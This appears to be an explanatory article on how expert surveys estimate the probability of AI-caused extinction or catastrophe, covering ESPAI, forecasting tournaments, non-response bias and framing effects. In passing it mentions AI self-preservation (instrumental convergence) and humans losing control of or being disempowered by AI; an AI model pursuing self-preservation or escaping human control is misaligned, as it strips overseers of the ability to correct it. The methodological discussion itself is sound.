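# How policymakers use expert probability surveys, and where they go wrong

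## What is an expert probability survey, and how does its result reach a decision?

An expert probability survey is a questionnaire in which specialists state, usually as percentages, how likely they think an event is. Researchers use these surveys when a decision cannot wait and nobody has the accident records or repeated trials normally used to estimate a probability. Topics include the pace of climate change, the chance of a severe pandemic and the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. The best-known series on AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. One person's answer to the extinction question is informally called p(doom).

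Ministers and legislators rarely see the raw answers. Hundreds or thousands of replies become one figure, which goes through a paper, a news story and a briefing note before anyone acts on it.

### A probability for something that has never happened

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of how many houses have burned. No such record exists for human extinction, so a percentage for it can only express how strongly someone expects it, given what they know. Philosophers call this a degree of belief. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan equated probability with degree of belief in 1847, and Frank Ramsey developed the idea into a theory in 1926.

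The usual way to make a degree of belief precise is through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out one version, in which a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens. An expert who says 5% regards five pence as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays a pound. This definition is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Philosophers therefore often speak of the price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

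Some people may have no single fair price for the ticket. They might buy it at one penny but refuse to sell it for less than fifteen. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* raises this difficulty for the standard methods, which assume that a single probability can represent what an expert knows. Work on the foundations of decision theory has shown that this assumption can be false.

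A degree of belief is personal, but it has to obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives 10% to extinction caused by AI and 5% to extinction from any cause has made a mistake, whatever happens. A degree of belief also has to fit the evidence. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, notes that he would prove a poor judge of probability if he were 99.9% certain that he could fly off his roof. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when she gave a 70% chance of rain. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, so readers have to judge them by who gave them, on what evidence and in answer to what question.

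People often adopt an expert's probability as their own. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 10%, most of her listeners do too. This works less well when many experts disagree, and it assumes that people who know a subject well can also predict it well. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University warns that extensive knowledge may offer little basis for prediction, especially where the outcome depends on individual and social behaviour. The warning applies to AI, because its future depends heavily on what companies, governments and users choose to do.

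### Surveys, small panels, tournaments and models

Expert elicitation is any structured procedure that gets experts to state their judgments as probabilities or ranges, and a mass survey is its quickest form. For the 2023 ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The 2,778 who took part answered online, and most questions went to only a random subset of them to keep the form short. Such a survey is meant to measure what a whole field thinks, so its value depends on the response rate (the fraction of the people contacted who took the survey) and on avoiding non-response bias, which occurs when those who answer hold different views from those who do not.

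Morgan selects a small panel to cover the range of responsible opinion, not to be a representative sample, and the interviewer questions the experts closely. He illustrates this with a colleague who estimates the drive to the airport. Asked for the longest it could take, the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers that it once took 60 and he missed his flight. He eventually raises his maximum to 65, whereas an online form would have recorded his first answer.

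O'Hagan describes one such method, the Sheffield protocol, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). It uses about four to eight experts. They receive a dossier of evidence and training in probability judgments, and agree on an unambiguous definition of the quantity to be estimated. They then write down their estimates privately, explain their differences to each other with the help of a trained facilitator, and agree on a single probability distribution. In 2014 O'Hagan used the protocol with five experts for the UK Department of Health, to estimate how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Preparation took the whole morning, and work on the estimate began at 14:15.

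Other protocols keep the experts' final answers separate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons, and estimate again without having to agree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied it to nine cybersecurity experts. For every item, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence in that range, and written reasons. A single model of ransomware attacks required 50 such sets of answers per person, and the process took weeks or months. Researchers who want thousands of respondents therefore use a short form, and so learn little about the reasoning behind each answer.

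In a forecasting tournament, the organisers also score forecasts against events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them subject specialists and some "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they forecast alone, then debated within their own group, then with the other group, revising their forecasts as they went. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known. For instance, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%. The extinction questions cannot be scored this way, and people's accuracy on the short-run questions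 had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risk.

A model's output can look more objective than any of these because it is calculated, but someone still has to choose the inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds the probability of an AI catastrophe from four component probabilities. One of its scenarios combines components of 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% into a total of 0.38%, and the paper describes such inputs as "rough numerical guesses". Even when a model rests on well-tested physics, someone must judge how far to trust it. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, argue that planners should not take climate models' local projections at face value, and that expert judgment should have a central role in such projections.

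### Eleven answers, three summaries

Suppose eleven experts answer the question "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction within 100 years?" Their answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 40%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. Here that is the sixth answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, here 103 divided by 11, or about 9.4%. The share above a threshold is the fraction of respondents who gave at least a certain probability. Four of the eleven, or 36%, gave 10% or more.

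"Experts say 5%", "experts say 9%" and "a third of experts say at least 10%" are all fair descriptions of the same eleven answers. Readers who saw them in three different newspapers might well think the experts had changed their minds, or that the newspapers were reporting different surveys.

The three summaries also react differently when the answers change:

| | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
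|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven answers | 5% | 9.4% | 36% |
| The most worried expert says 90%, not 40% | 5% | 13.9% | 36% |
| The two who said 0% never reply | 5% | 11.4% | 44% |
| The four most worried all say 100% | 5% | 38% | 36% |

The median does not move. This makes it robust against one eccentric answer, but a third of the panel could also become certain of extinction without changing it. The mean depends on every answer, so one extreme reply can pull it a long way. It equals the average probability an outsider would hold after picking one of the eleven at random and adopting that person's view. The share above a threshold depends on where the threshold falls. Because people like round numbers, the exact wording matters. Four experts gave at least 10%, but only two gave more than 10%. Grace and colleagues use both "at least" and "more than" for the same result in different parts of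 their paper.

There is some evidence that combining answers improves them. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation on the questions with known answers. Morgan still prefers showing the whole range to combining experts' answers, because averaging experts who start from different theories may produce a result that represents nobody's judgment. In the invented panel, for example, no member believes 9.4%. O'Hagan raises the same problem when he asks, "Whose probability distribution is this?"

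### From the question to the decision

Typically, researchers ask experts a question, summarize their individual answers in a statistic, and publish it in a paper. The statistic then passes through a headline and a briefing before it informs a decision, and information can be lost at every step.

Survey designers have to put a broad worry into one sentence. ESPAI's general question about the long-run impact of advanced AI asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents could count lesser disasters under that outcome as well as extinction. Because of this ambiguity, AI Impacts added questions in 2022 that asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

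Survey answers are recorded without the reasons behind them. One respondent may write 5 after years of thought, and another may write it to mean "hardly any chance", but the form stores the same digit for both. Researchers then have to clean the data. When someone typed "<20" in the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues changed it to 20, which was reasonable but turned an upper limit into an estimate. The summary statistic then leaves out the spread of opinion, unless the researchers publish it alongside.

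The report that publishes a survey's results can change what a number means. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts for forecasts. According to *Introducing LEAP* and the discussion beneath it, one question asked the experts to predict what percentage of their fellow panelists would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. Their average prediction was 23%. The report first gave this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and the institute reworded the passage after readers objected.

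Headlines can also lead readers to mistake a median probability for the share of experts who expect the event. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. In the invented panel, nine of the eleven members think extinction is possible, but none think it more likely than not, so the share who expect it is zero.

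People who brief policymakers often replace numerical probabilities with words. Spiegelhalter recalls that in 1961 US military planners gave the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs a 30% chance of success. The report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". Kennedy approved the operation, which failed. Morgan reports that when members of a science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency attached numbers to such words, the lowest probability they would still call "likely" varied by a factor of about ten thousand between members.

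The official who decides may see only the word, or one figure without its range. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, the scientists William Sutherland and Mark Burgman complain that policymakers use expert evidence "as though it were data" and argue that they should therefore test it as strictly as data. An official who sees only a line in a briefing cannot do that. The decision also depends on the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it, as well as on the probability.

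### Event, horizon and condition

A newspaper reader can do without the details of data cleaning, but the number has no clear meaning without the event, the time horizon and any condition, because these define what it is a probability of.

The event comes first because people easily confuse similar disasters. In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. Reporting this as "experts see a 20% risk of extinction" more than triples the extinction estimate. The institute's later *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the event more precisely, as the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. It also has separate questions for a catastrophe from any source and a catastrophe that AI directly causes.

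The annual risk implied by a probability depends on the period it covers. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about one chance in 2,000 each year. Spread over a decade, it is about one in 200, and a government might reasonably treat the two very differently. Some ESPAI questions had no end date. In 2023 Grace and colleagues included the words "within the next 100 years" in a question for one group of respondents and left them out for another, and the answers differed little. Many respondents may never have had a definite period in mind.

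A condition is something the answer assumes to be true. Morgan's colleague assumed normal traffic, with no ice storm or presidential motorcade, so his 65-minute estimate for the drive would be a poor guide on a day with either. Respondents to ESPAI's question on long-run impact are told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An answer of 5% is therefore the chance of disaster if such machines exist. A reader who thinks there is only a 60% chance that anyone will ever build them should multiply 5% by 60%, which gives 3%.

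Conditions about policy are easier to overlook. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 areas of AI risk to have at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The headline finding includes the five-year horizon, but the condition "under current trajectories" appears only in the explanation below it. That condition matters more to an official than to most readers, because a new policy is meant to change the trajectory, and the experts did not estimate how likely catastrophic outcomes would be after that change.

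## Who has been asked about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and what did they say?

Experts have put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at under 1%, at 5% and at 25%, and much of the difference comes from which experts were asked. Some surveyors collect as many researchers' addresses in a field as they can and write to all of them. Others invite people who already work on catastrophic risk, or people with a record of good forecasts.

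### The AI authors in ESPAI

For the 2023 edition of ESPAI, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of about 21,800 people, and 2,778 of those 18,459 (15%) replied. A $50 reward had substantially raised the response rate in a small pilot, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone. Grace and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

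Nearly all respondents (2,704) answered the question on the long-run value of advanced AI. They gave the worst of its five outcomes, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome. Because 64% put some probability on both extremes, sorting AI researchers into optimists and doomsayers misdescribes most of them.

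The 2022 edition went to authors at only two of the conferences, and 738 people took part. The median for the worst outcome was also 5%, but the mean was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. The wider invitation in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the fall, because authors from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else that year. Answers to separate questions directly about extinction hardly changed between the two years, so it would be rash to conclude that the field had become less worried.

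AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in a comment on *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace*. They do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The newest published ESPAI figures therefore date from October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4.

### The 85% who did not reply

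The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, which leaves a lot of room for error. About 1,030 people, or 6% of everyone the survey contacted, said the worst outcome had at least a 10% chance. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if all the nonrespondents would have given lower answers, to 91%, if they all would have given 10% or more.

Even a modest difference in response rates between researchers with different views would matter. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose 17.3% of researchers with that view replied, but only 12.7% of the others did. Then only half the field would hold that view, and any wider gap in response rates would put the true median below 5%. If researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up about 23% of the field, not the 38% found among respondents.

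At least one prominent researcher declined to take part because of his opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". When a reader asked about the 2022 survey, AI Impacts guessed that worried researchers were "very slightly" more likely to answer.

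AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a longer defence, and its strongest argument concerns people who start the survey but don't finish it. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page. Even if the 5% who left were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the later extinction question, the medians would still be 5%.

Bias from researchers who never started the survey is harder to rule out. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have refused because of the extinction questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could have seen at most three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Some researchers may have recognised the organisers' names, but response rates were similar across different logos and affiliations.

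AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, at 84% of the average rate. They gave higher medians for extinction, so their lower response rate would make the survey understate concern. The journal version by Grace and colleagues reports that most groups responded at similar rates. These checks are useful, but they don't show whether non-respondents held different views about AI, which is the point in dispute.

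The best evidence on whether worried people were more likely to respond comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. For those who answered "very little" or "a little", the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they feared AI, yet their median probability of extinction or a similar loss of human power was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, a figure AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who work professionally on extinction risk from AI.

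This makes it very unlikely that committed worriers produced the 5% median. It is weaker evidence against missing sceptics, because someone who finds the subject silly might leave after the first few questions, however little thought they had given it. AI Impacts accepts that some people decline because of their opinions, but expects the effect on the results to be small. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be 10% of non-respondents, a figure AI Impacts doubts.

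If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the survey looks more representative of the field, but the 5% looks less like expert judgment. Grace and colleagues add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers.

ESPAI's 15% response rate is below the 26% median in an analysis of 199 surveys cited by AI Impacts, but above the roughly 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Its nearest rival, a 2025 survey of AI researchers led by University College London, had more respondents but a response rate of 4%. A low response rate can still bias the results even if it is common, so the case for ESPAI rests on the checks above.

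### Who pays, and who chooses the questions

AI Impacts has taken money from donors who regard AI as a possible threat to human survival, including Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. Critics suspect that such money shapes the results. AI Impacts replies that it has found funding for this kind of work easy to get, so it has little reason to please donors. Much of the money goes to the respondents. The organisation argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then let a donor's wishes bias the results.

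That is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but the more serious worry is that researchers who sincerely fear extinction may write questions that make it seem a natural thing to ask about. Dietterich's complaint is of this kind, as is another in the Scientific American article, that the six venues leave out the conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences may be more concerned with discrimination or labour rights than with extinction, and AI Impacts invited them only if they had also published at one of the six.

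Some features of the survey count against this charge. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their ability to pick out the most striking statistics afterwards. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. The choice of venues is still a limit, because ESPAI covers people who publish technical AI research, and a minister who wants to know how AI will affect society might reasonably want to consult other people too.

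### How much the choice of panel matters

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of efforts to prevent human extinction and similar disasters, polled its attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nine gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI authors.

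The organisers acknowledged that the sample probably leans towards people who already thought these risks deserved their attention. People who consider extinction a negligible danger are unlikely to become leaders in preventing it. Some attendees also answered after reading the agenda and the memos others had written for the meeting.

Respondents did not all have the same event in mind. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and attributed most of the risk to permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not be bad. The question named no cause, so it also covered nuclear war and engineered diseases.

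The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a cleaner comparison because AI specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the specialists gave 12% and the superforecasters about 2%.

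| Who answered | Why the organisers chose them | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, ESPAI 2023 | Recent publication at one of six AI venues | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines that outperform humans at every task | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Record of accurate forecasts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Knowledge of AI and its risks | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
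| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Leading role in work on extinction risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

Differences between the events explain some of the variation in the last column, but probably not most of it. One of ESPAI's extinction questions covered roughly the same event and period as the summit's question, though it counted only disasters caused by AI. Its median answer was 5%.

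The medians also don't show how much people within a group disagreed. When the tournament's specialists and superforecasters are combined, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI ran from below one in a million to 37%. That range leaves out seven people who answered exactly zero. Few participants changed their minds during months of debate, which included prizes for persuasive arguments.

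Superforecasters have better evidence of general forecasting skill, while AI specialists know more about the technology. The scores on the tournament's short-run questions don't show which matters more. An official who adopts the superforecasters' figure because they forecast well assumes that skill shown over months and years carries over to an unprecedented event many decades away. The specialists' figure may be too high, because people who find AI dangerous are more likely to make its dangers their profession.

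The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reduces one of these problems by including computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, a shift in their average answer is also more likely to reflect a change of mind than a change in who replied. Choosing the panel still depends on someone's judgment about who counts as an expert.

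### Do the unworried know less?

A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined why experts disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In it, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

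This result fits two explanations equally well. The arguments may persuade researchers who encounter them, as people who worry about AI may conclude, or researchers who already worry may seek out the arguments while those who find the worry far-fetched never learn the terms. Surveying each person only once can't distinguish between these explanations. Instrumental convergence is also a theoretical idea from the AI safety literature, and a researcher can know a great deal about building AI systems without having encountered the term.

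Given this result, a panel limited to people familiar with safety arguments will probably be more worried than the field. Without that limit, many members may be answering a question they have hardly considered.

### Catastrophe, tolerance and calls to slow down

Several recent surveys ask about outcomes other than extinction, and their results are easy to mistake for extinction estimates. MIT's study of 24 AI risks used a much lower threshold. According to MIT Sloan, it defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. The Covid-19 pandemic exceeded both the death and financial thresholds.

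When the experts assumed reasonable, cost-effective precautions instead of a continuation of current trends, the number of risks with a probability above 10% fell from 18 to five. This is probably the study's most useful result for officials, because it shows what the experts think precautions could achieve. The researchers warn against combining the probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and one kind of disaster may set off another.

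National security professionals, from former US under secretaries to retired flag officers, answered a different sort of question in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. This is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone with a low tolerance could answer this way while believing the risk to be 1%. "At or above" also combines people who find the risk only just acceptable with people who find it unacceptable. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. As with ESPAI, that is a reason to examine the questions closely, but it doesn't prove that the answers are wrong.

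*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. The nearest earlier figure comes from the 2023 ESPAI, in which Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

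Researchers may well have changed their minds in the three years between the two surveys. But the ESPAI question covered AI progress in general, not only the most advanced systems, and did not include "stop" as an option. Sandle's "more than half" includes both people who want a halt and people who want a somewhat slower pace, and a government would need very different laws to satisfy each group.

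## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Surveys also disagree because their questions differ. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or layout when its subject stays the same. To measure one, researchers randomly split respondents into groups, give each a different version of the question, and compare the answers. The groups should have similar opinions, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the wording or layout.

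Grace and colleagues built several such comparisons into ESPAI. Some changes made little difference. In 2023, half of the people who rated the priority of AI safety research saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, and the two halves gave similar ratings. Other changes moved a forecast by decades.

### Three versions of the extinction question

At the end of the 2023 survey, each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the deadline.

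| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could end in disaster. For example, people in full control of an AI system could use it to design a weapon. A loss-of-control disaster therefore can't be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind, yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher answers. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1% of the time. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey, which had far fewer people, with medians of 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one.

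Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a detailed scenario as more probable than a broader event that includes it, and "inability to control" describes such a scenario.

The doubling of the median makes this effect look bigger than it is, since the mean rose by only a fifth. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Here it jumped because the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, just over half.

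Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean by 1.8 points. A deadline should lower the answer, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

The discrepancy is larger between these questions and ESPAI's general question on the long-run impact of advanced AI, which asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9% there, against 16.2% for the direct question about AI advances. If anything, the general question should have produced the higher figure, because it covers other extremely bad outcomes and tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The layout may explain the reversal, because the general question made respondents leave some of the 100% for four other outcomes and the direct question did not. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians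 but not for the means.

None of these questions covers literal extinction alone. AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. It accepts that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction itself, and that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. The specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction alone, so the two figures are hard to compare directly.

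### How many years, or how likely?

ESPAI's questions about timing come in two formats. With fixed probabilities, respondents estimate how many years will pass before a milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. With fixed years, they estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for human-level AI, because of an old mistake that the researchers kept for consistency). Each person gets one format throughout.

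People should express the same opinion in both formats. Someone who thinks a machine has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely it is to arrive within 20 years.

The milestone of most interest is high-level machine intelligence, or machines that outdo people at every task. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of it 17 years away. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two formats. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. The forecast would have been 2040 with the first format alone and 2057 with the second.

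*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the unprocessed answers, which show that the difference does not come from curve-fitting. When the question fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. When it fixed the years and asked for probabilities, the median answers were 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years, roughly doubling the time to both a 10% and a 50% chance.

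In all three published editions of the survey, experts' answers implied later dates when the question gave fixed years and asked for probabilities than when it gave fixed probabilities and asked for years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the 2016 survey, noted that forecasting researchers already knew of such differences but had no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, and it averaged the two.

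Some evidence now favours fixed probabilities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate in both formats across several surveys. People who were accurate in the first survey tended to be accurate in the last, and this link was much stronger with fixed probabilities (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.26 for the other format). That makes the format better at identifying good forecasters. It doesn't show that the format gives the right date for an event decades away, and some participants were so confused by it that they put their five numbers in an impossible order. ESPAI had a similar problem in 2023, when 196 people gave answers in which the chance that a milestone had been reached fell over time.

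### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues also asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Another 774 estimated when someone could build machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The researchers told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

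An occupation is a collection of tasks. If a machine can do every task better than a person, it is hard to see which occupation could remain out of reach. But the forecast for an even chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The unprocessed medians that Adamczewski published are also far apart, with a gap of 50 years at the even chance:

| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks | All occupations |
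|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Forecasts for when machines will master every occupation have been more than sixty years later than forecasts for every task in each published edition of the survey. In 2016 the forecasts were 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations, a difference of 77 years. Where respondents had studied made a smaller difference, though the 2016 survey became known partly for it. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to master every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

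Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two groups' answers differed, but they suggest several possible explanations. The occupations group had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made full automation seem further off. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In trial interviews, some people also seemed to think that "occupations" included physical work that "tasks" did not bring to mind, or that the question required employers to actually use the machines.

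If people read the two words so differently, they were forecasting different events, and the gap is not strictly a framing effect. This distinction doesn't help readers of the results much, because they can't tell from the published definitions what respondents had in mind.

A different approach supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. Extrapolating that pace gives a median of 19 more years, close to the forecast for tasks and far from the one for occupations. But each extrapolation covers only one area of AI and assumes a constant pace.

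Adamczewski argues for pooling the two groups' answers, which gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2073. He expects readers to remember a single date whatever researchers do. He found that of seven academic works that cited the 2023 survey and gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the date for tasks. Pooling would prevent this, but it would hide how changing one noun changes the answer. He also concedes that a strict reader might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". He also suggests reporting two points instead of a single year, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which is more useful to officials.

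### One in how many?

The largest framing effect in this field comes from a survey of the public. Besides running its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten probabilities for comparison, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

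Two percent is 1 in 50, so the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which of them mattered. A cleaner experiment would give one group the same examples written as percentages, and another group the "1 in X" format with no examples.

The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. One of the examples was the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States, at 1 in 10 million, and the median graduate then judged extinction by AI to be a third as likely. A list of very rare events may pull answers down, just as a percentage scale may pull them up because people mostly use it for numbers between 1 and 99.

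If AI researchers reacted in the same way, ESPAI's 5% would mean very little. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that they would:

- Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to write a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. It would be odd if they meant those figures literally while the people who wrote 5% meant something minuscule.
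- Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. If a reminder of rare events were enough to bring estimates down, these people would probably have come across one already.
- To AI Impacts' knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable.

The argument about whole numbers is the weakest, because the graduates' own median for extinction from any cause was 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million on the other scale. They don't seem to have been rounding up a tiny number. More likely, both answers felt to them like "very unlikely". The point about people who have thought more is also not decisive, since worry may have prompted the thinking. The high answers are better evidence, because a researcher who writes 50% does not mean a remote possibility,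 and one in ten respondents gave at least 25% even on ESPAI's general question.

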